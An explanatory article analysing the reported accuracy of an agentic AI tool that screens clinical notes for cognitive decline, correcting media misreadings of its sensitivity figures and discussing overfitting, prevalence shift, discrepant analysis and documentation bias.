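Live Science also reported that by the end of refinement the system "agreed with the clinicians about 91% of the time". The 91% is sensitivity, which covers only the patients with a concern. Agreement across all the refinement records was probably about 93%. A few lines later, Live Science gives the validation sensitivity of 62%, which readers could mistakenly compare with the 91% as if both measured overall agreement. Sensitivity fell from 91% to 62%, while overall agreement fell from about 93% to 86%.

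The drop in sensitivity happened in the validation set, as TechTarget reported. Fierce Healthcare mistakenly placed it in the refinement set, which would suggest that the agents had failed to improve their prompt. They had improved it until it reached 91% sensitivity during refinement, but the finished prompt then did worse on other patients.

Bell and colleagues explain that ruling out a condition takes a negative result on a highly sensitive test, while a positive result on a highly specific test helps to rule it in. TUN's *New AI ‘Clinical Team’ Spots Early Signs of Cognitive Decline* reverses this logic when it says the system reached "very high accuracy in ruling out problems" and could become a safety net. In the reconstructed validation table, 16 of the 99 unflagged patients, about one in six, had a documented concern, so a doctor should not take the absence of a flag as reassurance.

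*Mass General Brigham develops autonomous AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, matches the figures to the right datasets. However, it describes the 98% as the share of patients in whom the system correctly ruled out "cognitive impairment", when the labels recorded whether the patients' notes documented cognitive concerns, not whether the patients were impaired.

In April 2026, the New England Council's *Mass General Brigham researchers harness AI to detect early signs of Alzheimer’s* (2026) reported that the tool correctly detected early signs of possible cognitive problems 88% of the time, and referred readers to the *Boston Globe*. The hospital network is a member of the council. This figure is the hardest to trace, as it is not among the accuracy figures that the team announced in January. It may be overall agreement across all 200 patients, since the inferred counts give about 23 errors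 in the two sets together, or roughly 88% agreement. If so, most of the correct answers were for patients whom the system correctly did not flag or came from records that the agents had used to refine the prompt. In the validation set, the system detected 62% of the documented concerns.

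## Why did the system miss more cases in validation?

The team's main explanation is that fewer of the validation patients had a concern. CLAI attributes the fall in sensitivity from 91% to 62% to this "prevalence shift", which it describes as a calibration problem that every medical AI system faces when it moves from development into use. HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026) repeats the explanation. It can't be right as it stands, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who have a concern and doesn't depend on the number of other patients.

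Suppose the refinement set had 36 patients with a concern and 36 without, and the prompt found 33 of the first group, or 92%. Adding another 36 patients without a concern would lower the positive share from one-half to one-third. The prompt would still find the same 33 of 36, or 92%, because the Specialist reads each patient's notes separately and with the same instructions.

A prevalence shift does cause other problems. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers for 30 medical tasks and tested them on sets in which one class was up to ten times as common as another (*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*). The models' probability estimates became less reliable, the best cut-off between "yes" and "no" moved, and F1 changed by as much as 0.46. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, stayed reliable at any prevalence.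 In the January study, balanced accuracy fell from about 93% to 80%, so something besides prevalence must have changed.

The conservative design that the authors mentioned to TechTarget could explain why the system misses more patients than it wrongly flags. But the system had the same design when it reached a sensitivity of 91% on the refinement set.

### Different patients, different notes

Where a condition is less prevalent, cases are often milder, which can reduce a test's sensitivity. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many conditions lie on a continuous scale, with a cut-off between people who have the condition and people who don't. A test makes most of its mistakes near that cut-off. Many patients with impairment in a memory clinic are far past it, but more of those in general practice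 are only just past it. A test that worked well in the clinic will therefore typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in general practice.

Their simulations suggest that the effect can be large. When 20% of people had the disease and severity varied smoothly across the population, the simulated test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two distinct groups, at the same prevalence, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%. A study can create two such groups by recruiting its patients from a hospital and its healthy controls from the community.

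The January results moved in the direction the spectrum effect predicts, although the rise in specificity from about 95% to 98% is too small to mean much in sets this size. Evidence from real tests is mixed. Leeflang, Reitsma and colleagues (2013), in *Variation of a test's sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, found a significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in eight of 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where disease was more common, but sensitivity showed no consistent pattern.

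The spectrum effect can explain the January drop only if the patients with a concern differed between the refinement and validation sets. Both sets came from the same registry and the same three years, so if the team picked the positive records for each set at random, those records would have differed only by chance. They could have differed more if, say, the team picked clear examples for refinement and took records as they came for validation. The public accounts don't explain how the team chose the records.

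Mass General Brigham reported that the system struggled when a concern appeared only in a problem list (the running list of diagnoses and complaints in a patient's record), with no supporting narrative. It also failed to recognise some clinical indicators. If 42 validation patients had a concern, as the earlier estimate suggests, a sensitivity of 91% would have meant finding 38 of them instead of 26. Twelve patients with little supporting documentation could therefore account for the whole drop in sensitivity.

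Some of the evidence may not have been in the notes. The reviewers who labelled the patients had the complete record, and no prompt could help the system find a concern that the notes left out. An expert later judged the system correct on seven of its 16 misses, but even without those seven patients, sensitivity would have been only 74% (26 of 35). The refinement set presumably contained similar labels, and the system still reached 91% sensitivity there.

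### A prompt that fits the refinement set too closely

Pythia's way of handling missed concerns could explain why such labels did less damage during refinement. When the label is "yes" but the notes contain little to support it, the Sensitivity Improver still has to point to evidence that the Specialist overlooked. It might pick an incidental detail, such as a change of pharmacy, which the Summarizer might then turn into a rule. The new rule would catch this patient but few others.

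Statisticians call this *overfitting*. *TextReg* (2026), a paper on refining prompts automatically, describes how an overfitted prompt often gets longer and accumulates narrow instructions that come from particular examples.

The best evidence for overfitting in the January study is that F1 fell much less for the experts' prompts, from 0.87 to 0.81, than for the agents' prompt. If the experts' prompts had 87% sensitivity and specificity on the refinement set and kept both in validation, the lower share of positive records alone would have reduced their F1 to about 0.82. Their actual score was close to that, which suggests that the validation records were not much harder in general. The agents' prompt scored well below the 0.90 that the same calculation gives for it.

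This comparison has some weaknesses. The experts' expected validation score could range from about 0.79 to 0.85, depending on which combination of sensitivity and specificity produced the F1 of 0.87. The experts also worked with three language models, and a better model might have handled sparse notes that the agents' model could not. Still, an explanation that applies equally to both approaches, such as prevalence, can't account for the difference between them.

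Other researchers have found that prompts can overfit badly when there are few examples. In *MAGE* (2026), researchers used GEPA, the method that keeps a varied pool of prompts, with only 30 training examples. The refined prompts scored 34.0% on the test questions, down from 62.4% for the starting prompt. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts for checking whether evidence supports a claim. Both got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their scores on 120 new examples differed by more than eight percentage points.

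The January refinement set had only about 36 positive patients, so a rewrite that catches four more of them raises sensitivity by 11 points, even if it relies on details peculiar to those four rather than on general signs of decline.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but it probably inflated the refinement figure. Pythia stops as soon as a prompt meets both thresholds, so it tends to stop on a round where chance has improved the results.

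The team could distinguish between these explanations by running the unrefined starting prompt on both sets of records, which it already has. If that prompt was also much less sensitive in validation, the validation records were harder. If it did about equally well on both sets, the refinement process would be the more likely cause.

### What happened when the team tried rarer symptoms

In February 2026 the group published an experiment that shows more directly how refinement can go wrong. Cagan and colleagues split 400 labelled notes into a development half, on which Pythia refined its prompts, and a validation half. They ran seven rounds of refinement for each of three symptoms and tested every round's prompt on both halves. The F1 scores below come from the validation half, except in the row marked "development".

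| | Shortness of breath | Chest pain | Brain fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of notes with the symptom | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| Approximate number in each half | 46 | 24 | 6 |
| F1, round one | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| F1, round seven | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Change | −45% | −17% | −64% |
| F1 with guiding agent, development | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| F1 with guiding agent | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| F1 with selector agent | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
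| Best F1 of any round | 0.76 (round six) | 0.72 (round one) | 0.44 (round two) |
| F1, experts' keyword list | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.058 |

For all three symptoms, the last prompt was worse than the first. Results for brain fog varied the most, with sensitivity swinging between 1.0 and 0.0 from round to round. In rounds three and six, the prompt found no cases but still had an accuracy of at least 95%. The researchers call these widening swings between being too strict and too lenient *optimization instability*.

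The researchers tried two ways of controlling it. A *guiding agent* checked the results after each round and, if they had not improved, told the system to try a different approach. A *selector agent* picked the prompt with the best development F1 at the end. The researchers concluded that the guiding agent made overfitting worse and that the selector prevented the worst failures.

The brain fog results depend on just six positive notes, 3 per cent of the 200. The keyword list's score confirms this number, because flagging all 200 notes when six are positive gives an F1 of 12 ÷ 206, or 0.058. Each missed case therefore lowers sensitivity by about 17 points, and the swing from 1.0 to 0.0 comes from different answers on those six notes. One note could also account for the gap between the selected prompt and the best one. With one false alarm, finding one of the six cases gives an F1 of 0.25,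 and finding two gives 0.44.

A prompt that finds none of six real cases has still failed, and a hospital would want to know this can happen. But six cases are too few to measure how often it happens or to tell which fix works better.

Cagan and colleagues also claim that the instability was worse for rarer symptoms, with severity "inversely proportional to class prevalence". The F1 losses don't follow that order. Shortness of breath was the most common symptom and lost 45%, while chest pain was about half as common and lost 17%. The claim fits the swings in sensitivity better, since only brain fog fell to zero. But brain fog is vague as well as rare, and doctors describe it in many ways, so it's hard to tell whether rarity caused the drop. A cleaner test would be to take one symptom, remove positive notes until it became rare, and repeat the run several times.

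The decline was also less steady than a comparison of the first and last rounds suggests. The sixth prompt for shortness of breath had the best score of all seven, 0.76, but the score fell to 0.41 after the next rewrite. If the team had stopped one round earlier, it would have reported a slight improvement.

The selector succeeded by picking round one for all three symptoms, so stopping Pythia after that round would have given the same results. It is unclear whether round one used the first rewrite or the starting prompt, which contained only the symptom's name. If it used the starting prompt, refinement contributed nothing to the selected prompts' lead over the keyword lists for brain fog and chest pain. If it used the first rewrite, that rewrite may have helped.

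The evidence that the guiding agent caused overfitting is weaker than the researchers suggest. They point to the gap between its development and validation scores, but that gap was large only for brain fog. It was 0.09 for chest pain, and for shortness of breath the validation score was higher. They also don't report development scores for the runs without a guiding agent, so readers can't tell whether the agent widened the gap.

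CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's own summary, states that the swings intensified under the guiding agent, but the paper reports that the agent reduced them on the development half. The post also suggests that the system learned to raise its scores by becoming more conservative until it detected nothing. But Pythia works from sensitivity, specificity and F1, and a prompt that finds no cases has an F1 of zero. The reported collapses were also in the validation half, which Pythia doesn't use when it rewrites a prompt. High accuracy could mislead a reader who saw only that figure, but Pythia wasn't optimizing for it.

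In the February experiment, a large gap appeared without any planned change in prevalence, which is its most useful result for the January study. Both halves of the data came from the same 400 notes, but with the guiding agent the F1 for brain fog still fell from 0.47 to zero. The two more common symptoms had numbers of positive records closer to the January study's, and their gaps were much smaller than the January drop from 0.93 to 0.74. This comparison may not be fair, because the February experiment used a larger model and single notes. If the instability comes from having too few positive examples, it is also unlikely to have caused the January drop, since half the January refinement set was positive.

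### Would the proposed remedies work?

CLAI proposes "threshold optimization, prevalence-aware recalibration, and cost-sensitive learning" as remedies. All are standard for models that produce a numerical score for each patient. The Specialist outputs "yes" or "no" with an explanation, so the team would first have to obtain a score from it.

It could do so by looking at the probabilities behind the answer. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word. Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds*, turn two of these into a score:

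score = P(yes) ÷ [P(yes) + P(no)]

If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30 and "no" a probability of 0.60, the score is 0.33. The model would normally output "no", which is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the hospital would flag the patient.

Wienholt and colleagues tested this on medical images. When they asked a 27-billion-parameter model whether chest X-rays were normal, it classified every one as abnormal. When they lowered the threshold to 0.005, a value chosen on separate images, it correctly classified 94.5% of the normal X-rays and 69.6% of the abnormal ones. The model's probabilities could therefore help separate normal X-rays from abnormal ones, even though the default threshold did not. For 11 of 13 findings, the best threshold was below 0.5, so the model had been giving too many "no" answers. If the same is true of the Specialist, a lower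 threshold could recover some of the missed concerns.

The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which a hospital running Llama on its own computers would have. The Specialist's explanations are a bigger obstacle, because if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning may push the final probability close to 0 or 1 and leave little room to adjust it. Wienholt and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. The team could ask for the answer first, although that might change the answers.

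The scores may also be unreliable. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B, the model CLAI names for the January system. The researchers had the model choose between "A" for true and "B" for false, then swapped the letters. The probability the model gave to the same answer shifted by 19.7% on average. A hospital could ask each question both ways and average the results, which would take twice as many model calls.

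A new threshold would need to be tested on new patients too. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends fixing the threshold in advance when users will see only a yes or no. If the team chose a threshold because it worked well on the existing validation set, that set could no longer serve as an independent test of it.

Recalibration could make the system miss even more cases. Godau and colleagues adjust a model's scores to the prevalence expected in the new setting, which reduced errors by a quarter on average in their image tasks. *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a later paper on this approach, reports that the new prevalence can be estimated from data. But when a condition is less common in the new setting, the adjustment lowers every patient's score. If the share of positive cases falls from one-half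 to one-third, the adjustment halves the odds of a concern, so a score of 0.60 becomes 0.43. With the threshold still at 0.5, that patient would no longer be flagged. The probabilities would be more realistic, but sensitivity would fall further unless the hospital also lowered the threshold.

*Cost-sensitive learning* means training a model to treat some errors as more serious than others. *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025) reports that, in models that predict deaths in intensive care, giving more weight to the rarer outcome had the usual effect of raising sensitivity and lowering specificity. Pythia doesn't train the model, so it has no training errors to weight. The team could get a similar effect by setting a higher sensitivity threshold for the loop, or by replacing F1 with a score that penalises misses more heavily. However, the January prompt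 already had a sensitivity of 91% on the refinement set, which left only about three missed concerns for the agents to learn from.

All three remedies would help most if the system ranks patients well but uses the wrong cutoff. If the prompt has overfitted, the team needs more labelled patients and a separate set for choosing between prompts. Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend developing and evaluating a test on separate groups of patients, both drawn from the population in which doctors will use it. For a screening tool, that would mean refining the prompt on records from ordinary clinics, including those of patients with only slight signs of cognitive decline.

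Another option is to reward prompts that produce the same answers when they are reworded. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase each candidate prompt and counted how many answers changed. They chose prompts for both accuracy and stability, which reduced the number of changed answers across tasks and models, sometimes with a small loss of accuracy. This method might discourage rules that work only in one precise wording, but a stable prompt can still give wrong answers about new patients.

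When a concern is missing from the notes, the hospital would have to give the model more of the patient's record, because a better prompt or a lower threshold cannot recover it. If the concern is already in the problem list, a simple search of that list would find it.

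## Were the system's apparent errors really errors?

Clinical experts who reviewed the system's 16 apparent misses in validation judged it clinically correct on seven, or 44%, according to HealthDay. Those seven seem to have been disputes about what counts as a cognitive concern, while the other nine were still considered errors. Live Science reported that the experts reread the records on which the system and the original reviewers had disagreed, without knowing which classification came from the AI.

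*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of research methods, warns that experts who know a test's result may let it influence their own verdict, so blinding was sensible. But it may have been imperfect. Mass General Brigham wrote that the expert "validated the AI's reasoning", and if that means the expert read the system's written explanations, their style could have revealed that an AI wrote them. Accounts also differ on whether one expert or several reread the cases. With only 16 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from about 23% to 67%.

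### Why the hospital reports 58%

Mass General Brigham gave a higher figure in its news release, saying the expert supported the system in 58% of disagreements, and TechTarget repeated it. The two percentages appear to have different denominators. The 44% covers only missed concerns in the validation set, while the 58% seems to cover all disagreements. The public accounts don't include the counts behind the 58%.

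The validation set alone probably didn't produce the 58% figure. By the earlier reconstruction, that set had about 18 disagreements, made up of 16 misses and two false alarms. Even if the expert had sided with the system on both false alarms, the expert would have agreed with it in only nine of 18 cases, or 50%. The refinement set would add about five more disagreements. A total of 14 of 24, or 58%, is possible if the expert sided with the system in nearly every case outside the 16 misses. The figure might also include disagreements over the answers that the experts' prompts produced.

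The 44% figure is more useful because it comes with a count and covers patients whose records the agents had not used to refine the prompt.

### What the experts agreed with

In all seven cases, the original reviewers had marked a concern and the system had not, and the experts found the system's answer defensible. So in none of the seven did the AI catch a decline that the doctors had missed.

Some of the team's statements suggest otherwise. After reporting the 44%, CLAI added that "sometimes the AI saw patterns that initial human review missed." A false negative can't be an example, because the system found no concern in those cases. An example would have to be a false alarm where an expert reread the record and found a real concern that the first reviewer had missed. The validation set had only about two false alarms. The 58% may include such cases, but the public accounts don't describe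 any.

Estiri gave Live Science an explanation that fits the seven cases better. In many of the cases where the experts agreed with the AI, he said, it had applied clinical definitions more conservatively than the doctors. It did not flag patients whose notes never directly described memory problems, confusion or another change in thinking, even if a diagnosis of cognitive decline appeared elsewhere in the record. So some of the seven may already have had a diagnosis. Failing to flag such people matters little for screening, since a clinician has already noticed the problem, but it would be odd to describe them as free of cognitive concerns.

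Disagreements over labels often come from different definitions. *Core open science practices in major medical journals* describes a project in which trained evaluators extracted facts from medical articles and an expert settled their disagreements. The project corrected roughly a third of the data-sharing labels it audited, and the researchers attributed many such corrections to different definitions rather than oversight. The January team faced a similar choice about whether a diagnosis with no supporting description counts as a concern. Deciding this before the test would have avoided some of the disputes.

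CLAI also argues that the result challenges the assumption that human annotation is always the gold standard. The argument is fair, but the second review also relied on human annotation.

### Does the correction raise sensitivity to 74%?

If the seven disputed patients move from "concern" to "no concern", the reconstructed validation results change as follows.

| | Original labels | Seven labels changed |
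|---|---|---|
| Patients with a concern | 42 | 35 |
| Concerns found | 26 | 26 |
| Concerns missed | 16 | 9 |
| Sensitivity | 62% | 74% |
| Specificity | 98% | 98% |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The corrected F1 is slightly above the 0.81 that the experts' prompts scored, but comparing the two would be unfair because the 0.81 is still based on the original labels. Nobody has reported how the seven changes would affect it.

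Another, more basic problem, which statisticians call *discrepant analysis* or *discrepant resolution*, arises when researchers recheck only the cases where a new test disagrees with the existing standard and then recalculate the test's accuracy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, advises companies against this in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

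In the guidance's example, a new test and an imperfect older one agree on 211 of 220 people and disagree on nine. A definitive test then shows that the new test was right about eight of the nine. The table compares the new test's apparent sensitivity before and after this correction with its true sensitivity, which requires giving all 220 people the definitive test.

| Standard for comparison | People with the condition | New test positive | Sensitivity |
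|---|---|---|---|
| Older test | 44 | 40 | 90.9% |
| Older test, with the nine disagreements settled | 46 | 45 | 97.8% |
| Definitive test on everyone | 51 | 44 | 86.3% |

The correction moved the estimate further from the truth, even though the definitive test was right about all nine people. The two tests had agreed on seven other people and were wrong about all of them, including six who had the condition. These errors went unnoticed because nobody rechecked the people on whom the tests agreed.

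Rechecking only disagreements can turn errors into correct answers but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Flipping a coin for each of the January study's 16 misses would reclassify eight as correct on average, raising sensitivity from 62% to 76% (26 of 34). The expert review raised it slightly less, to 74%. The experts presumably weren't guessing, but the increase isn't evidence of that.

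### What might the agreements have hidden?

The system and the original reviewers agreed on about 109 validation patients, and the published accounts do not mention anyone rechecking those cases. In about 83 of them, neither had found a concern. If an expert had reread those records and found seven missed concerns (8%), sensitivity would have fallen back to 62%.

Both had marked the other 26 patients as having a concern, but some of those labels may also have had little support in the notes. The experts rejected seven of the 42 positive labels in the validation set, or one in six. At the same rate, about six of the 36 positive labels in the refinement set would be doubtful. The system disagreed with only about three positive labels there, so it would have agreed with at least three doubtful ones. If three of the 26 shared concerns in the validation set also lacked support, they would count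 as false alarms. Sensitivity would then be 72%, and the share of flags that were correct would drop from 93% to 82%.

Errors may be less common than that among cases where the AI and the human reviewers agreed. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system*, a study of an AI that reads eye scans, senior graders reclassified 12 disputed cases and only one undisputed case. But two readers are probably less likely to make the same mistake on a retinal scan than on three years of clinical notes. Agreements also outnumbered disagreements by about six to one in the January validation set, so even a low error rate among them could matter.

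*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, reports that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity from the disagreements alone. It recommends also rechecking at least some of the agreements against the best available standard. The validation set had only about 127 patients, so the experts could have reread every record.

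The 62% should remain the study's main result, but the 74% has some use as a rough check on how much that result depends on disputed labels. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, treats its own figures this way. A person settled items on which two AI judges disagreed, and the researchers described the resulting accuracy as "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". (A *sensitivity analysis* tests how much a result depends on an assumption and is unrelated to a screening test's sensitivity.)

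### The system had less to read

Fierce Healthcare presented the system's performance as more impressive because the system had only the notes, while the original reviewers had the full record. This difference also makes the seven cases harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the public accounts how much of the record the experts reread.

Estiri said in the hospital's release that the AI often made defensible judgments "based on the evidence in the notes", which suggests that the experts judged the system on what it could read. In that case, they found that the notes did not support a flag, but they may not have rejected the original reviewers' conclusion that the wider record contained a concern.

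The 74% sensitivity would then be a rough, probably optimistic estimate of how well the model detects concerns in the notes it receives. A hospital that wants to find every patient with a concern anywhere in their records needs the 62% figure, which would estimate the share of those patients the system finds.

The eye-scan study handled unequal information more carefully. Its graders judged each case with the current scan alone, then with earlier scans, and finally with the medical records too. This lets researchers separate mistakes in reading a scan from mistakes caused by missing information. The January team could do the same by having one group of clinicians label patients from the notes and another from the full record.

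### Which errors kept recurring?

The system performed poorly on concerns that appeared only in a problem list. For example, "memory loss" might be listed between "hypertension" and "knee pain", while three years of notes mention only the knee pain. Fierce Healthcare reported that the system did well with fuller material, such as the history of a patient's current illness, examination findings and a doctor's clinical reasoning.

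This pattern closely resembles the one Estiri used to explain why the experts often sided with the AI. In both, the record names a problem that the notes don't describe. The hospital counts such cases among the AI's errors, yet Estiri described its tendency not to flag similar patients as conservative judgment. The cases may differ in where the entry appeared. Doctors' notes often include a copy of the problem list, so the model may have read some entries and given them too little weight. Other diagnoses may have been in parts of the record that it never received. The public accounts don't give enough detail to tell.

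The system also missed some clinical indicators, which the hospital's release doesn't list. It may have missed a line such as "continue donepezil", which refers to an Alzheimer's drug but not to memory, or a low cognitive test score that the doctor recorded without comment. Errors like these are harder to defend as caution, because the evidence is in the notes and a neurologist would recognise it. They may also be easier to fix, since a prompt can list the common drugs and test scores.

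### What do the labels measure?

A reader might want the system to determine whether a patient's record contains a cognitive concern, whether the patient is impaired, or whether someone should follow up. The answers can differ, as these invented patients show.

| Patient | Concern in the record? | Impaired? | Follow up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man at the blood-pressure visit | Yes | Unknown without testing | Yes |
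| A woman whose dementia a memory clinic already treats | Yes | Yes | No, she already has care |
| A man with an old "memory loss" entry who has since tested normal | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A woman who hides her trouble with bills from her doctor | No | Yes | Yes |

The study's labels are answers to the first question. A system that matched these labels perfectly would flag the first three patients but not the fourth, although only the first and fourth need follow-up.

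Even the first question depends on the rules for labelling. At the same hospital network, Noori and colleagues labelled a patient positive if the record contained a dementia-related diagnosis code or medicine, or worries that relatives had reported in phone calls. They labelled a patient "cognitively normal" only if the record contained some evidence of this, such as the patient still working, and they had a third label, "undetermined". The public accounts of the January study mention only positive and negative records. If the January team used similar rules and left out undetermined patients, it would have removed some of the hardest cases. The FDA warns that doing so makes a test look better than it will be in practice.

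Another project at the network came closer to answering the second question. For *Evaluation of Claims-Based Ascertainment of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, three clinicians judged from electronic records whether patients had dementia, so they still depended on what other clinicians had written down. Those records might miss many cases. *Case Definition for Diagnosed Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Medicare* found some evidence of dementia in the records of 8 million people, and estimated that another 12 million could have it if 60% of cases go undetected. Direct testing would be a better standard, although Moura told Fierce Healthcare that even a three-and-a-half-hour evaluation can leave doubt.

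The third question is closest to the team's stated aim of finding patients who might need a formal assessment, and researchers could test it directly. The FDA accepts "a health condition that should prompt clinical action" as something a test can look for, and suggests that an expert panel can write the criteria when no standard exists. The panel should write them independently of the new test's results, ideally before the study begins. For this system, clinicians could agree in advance on what makes a patient worth assessing, exclude people who already receive care, then label the records without seeing the AI's answers.

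## How does it compare with other automated screens?

Most published screens that read clinical notes have a higher reported sensitivity than the 62% in the January validation test. *Natural language processing of electronic health records for early detection* (Shankar, Bundele and Mukhopadhyay, 2025) reviewed 18 studies of such screens, two-thirds of which used fixed rules rather than machine learning. The median sensitivity was 88% and the median specificity was 96%. The January system would rank in the bottom quarter for sensitivity and the top half for specificity.

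This ranking doesn't reliably show which software is better, because the studies differ in what the software had to find, which patients the researchers chose and what they counted as a correct answer. Each of these can affect a score as much as the quality of the software does.

### Scoring passages instead of patients

The closest comparison is a two-stage system from the same hospital network, which Wang and colleagues described in October 2026. The system splits each note into passages of up to 300 words, and Med42, the small clinical version of Llama, checks every passage for a cognitive concern. GPT-4o, a much larger and more expensive OpenAI model, then rechecks only the flagged passages to remove false alarms. GPT-4o ran in a Microsoft cloud environment that meets US health-privacy rules, whereas the January system kept all notes on the hospital's own computers.

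The researchers tested the system on 500 passages. Two annotators labelled them, and a neurologist settled their disagreements.

| | Med42 alone | Med42, then GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| PPV | 64.7% | 93.5% |
| F1 | 0.779 | 0.945 |

Most of the remaining false alarms came from ambiguous mentions, often of delirium or another acute illness. The misses were mainly very indirect references, such as "memory unit", and local abbreviations. Some passages were hard for people too, since the annotators disagreed on one in ten of the first 100.

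This system's sensitivity of 95.7% is not directly comparable with the January system's 62%, because the labels drew on different information. In this study, the annotators judged each passage on the same words that the models read. The January reviewers had the complete record, so their labels could include concerns that the notes never mentioned.

The January system also gave one answer per patient rather than one per passage. In Wang and colleagues' data, patients with a documented concern had an average of 3.4 notes that mentioned one, so a system could miss two of those notes and still flag the patient. But one mistake anywhere in the record is enough to flag someone wrongly. If a system had a specificity of 98.5% per passage, which the two stages achieved in the test, and its errors were independent, a patient with 50 passages and no concern would have a 53% chance of at least one false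 flag. The real rate must be much lower, as the system flagged only 13.8% of all patients. Most passages in an ordinary record are about things like knee pain, which are easier to dismiss than those in the test.

The third problem is how the researchers chose the test passages. Only 1.2% of the notes contained concerns, so a random sample of 500 passages would have included very few. The researchers therefore picked passages based on Med42's answers, so that flagged ones made up a much larger share of the sample than of the archive. (They give the ratio of flagged to unflagged passages as 3 to 1, but their accuracy figures imply that Med42 had flagged about 139 of the 500, which is closer to 1 to 3.) As a result, the sample contains too few of the passages that Med42 didn't flag, and the concerns it missed are in those passages.

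*CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation* (2026) gives enough detail to show how much this can matter. The researchers wanted brain scans from healthy people, so they used a language model to search 210,761 clinical summaries for dementia, other brain disorders and mentions of cognitive impairment. A first prompt ruled out about 193,000 summaries. A second, more detailed prompt left at most 8,442 positives. The researchers checked 100 summaries by hand and reported a sensitivity of 96%, or 43 of 45. Only 25 of the 100 came from the group that the first prompt had ruled out, and both misses were among those 25. If 2 in 25 summaries in that whole group mentioned a relevant condition, the model missed about 15,400 summaries and found about 7,300, for a sensitivity of 32%.

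That estimate is very rough because it is based on only two errors. The same calculation for Wang and colleagues' system is also based on two errors, which Med42 made among about 361 rejected passages. If each of the 605,177 notes were a single passage, the system's sensitivity across the archive would be about 67%, though chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from 36% to 87%. Many notes contain several passages, which would lower the estimate further. The PPV of 93.5% is more reliable because it comes from a random sample of all the flagged passages.

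The similarity between 67% and 62% is not evidence that the two systems are equally good, because one figure is a share of passages and the other is a share of patients. To compare them, the hospital would have to run both systems on the same patients and score them against the same labels.

### What never reaches the notes

Wang and colleagues built their system to find out whose concerns doctors write down. Of the 15,750 older patients with normal test scores, 13.8% had a concern on record, and the rate varied with where they lived. The researchers ranked neighbourhoods using a US deprivation index, in which a higher percentile means a more deprived area.

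| Neighbourhood's national percentile | Patients | Share with a documented concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 (least deprived) | 8,278 | 14.6% |
| 21–40 | 4,972 | 13.1% |
| 41–100 (most deprived) | 1,821 | 10.9% |

Part of this gap comes from differences in age, health, medication, insurance and the number of notes. After the researchers adjusted for these and other factors, the odds of a documented concern were still 21% lower in the most deprived group than in the least deprived (95% interval 5% to 34%).

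Earlier studies have linked deprived neighbourhoods to a higher risk of cognitive decline and dementia, so people there are unlikely to have fewer problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that these residents seek help later and have fewer chances to bring up memory at appointments because other illnesses take priority. The study can't prove this because it had no independent measure of who was worried about their memory. It may also understate the gap, because its "most deprived" group starts at the 41st percentile, which includes neighbourhoods better off than the national median, and because it leaves out people who never had a cognitive test.

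Differences by race are even harder to judge, because 95.5% of the patients were White. The researchers found no significant difference between White patients and everyone else in how often notes contained concerns (13.8% against 15.0%). But the second group combines people with quite different rates, including 20% of Black patients (38 of 191) and 10% of Asian patients (18 of 174). These two rates come from small groups and aren't adjusted for age or health, so they can't show whether doctors document concerns equally well across racial groups.

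Medical history was more strongly associated with a documented cognitive concern than where patients lived. Patients with Parkinson's disease had about five times the odds of a documented concern, and those with a history of stroke or mini-stroke had about three and a half times the odds. The odds were 41% lower for people with high cholesterol. Patients with a concern also had more notes, with a median of 54 compared with 22 for those without one. So a screen based on notes will tend to find people who see doctors often and whose other illnesses already make those doctors think about cognition.

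Standard accuracy figures don't reveal this problem. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 150 older patients with real memory concerns, and doctors write down 120 of these in the richer neighbourhood and 90 in the poorer one. A system with a sensitivity of 62% flags 74 and 56 of them. Its measured sensitivity is the same in both places because the labels come from the same records, so the system appears fair. Yet it has found 50% of the people with concerns in the richer neighbourhood and 37% in the poorer one. A better prompt or a newer model could find more of the recorded concerns, but not those of the 30 people in the richer neighbourhood and 60 in the poorer one whose concerns nobody wrote down.

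Labels taken from diagnosis codes make this worse. *Explainable Patient-Level Cognitive Impairment Screening via Temporal, Semantic, and Psycholinguistic Multimodal AI* (2026) reports an accuracy of at least 99.997% for a system that reads notes and whose labels came from such codes. No test of cognition is that reliable. The researchers warn that their model may partly pick up how doctors document, how ill patients are and how much care they receive.

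### Reading a patient's whole history

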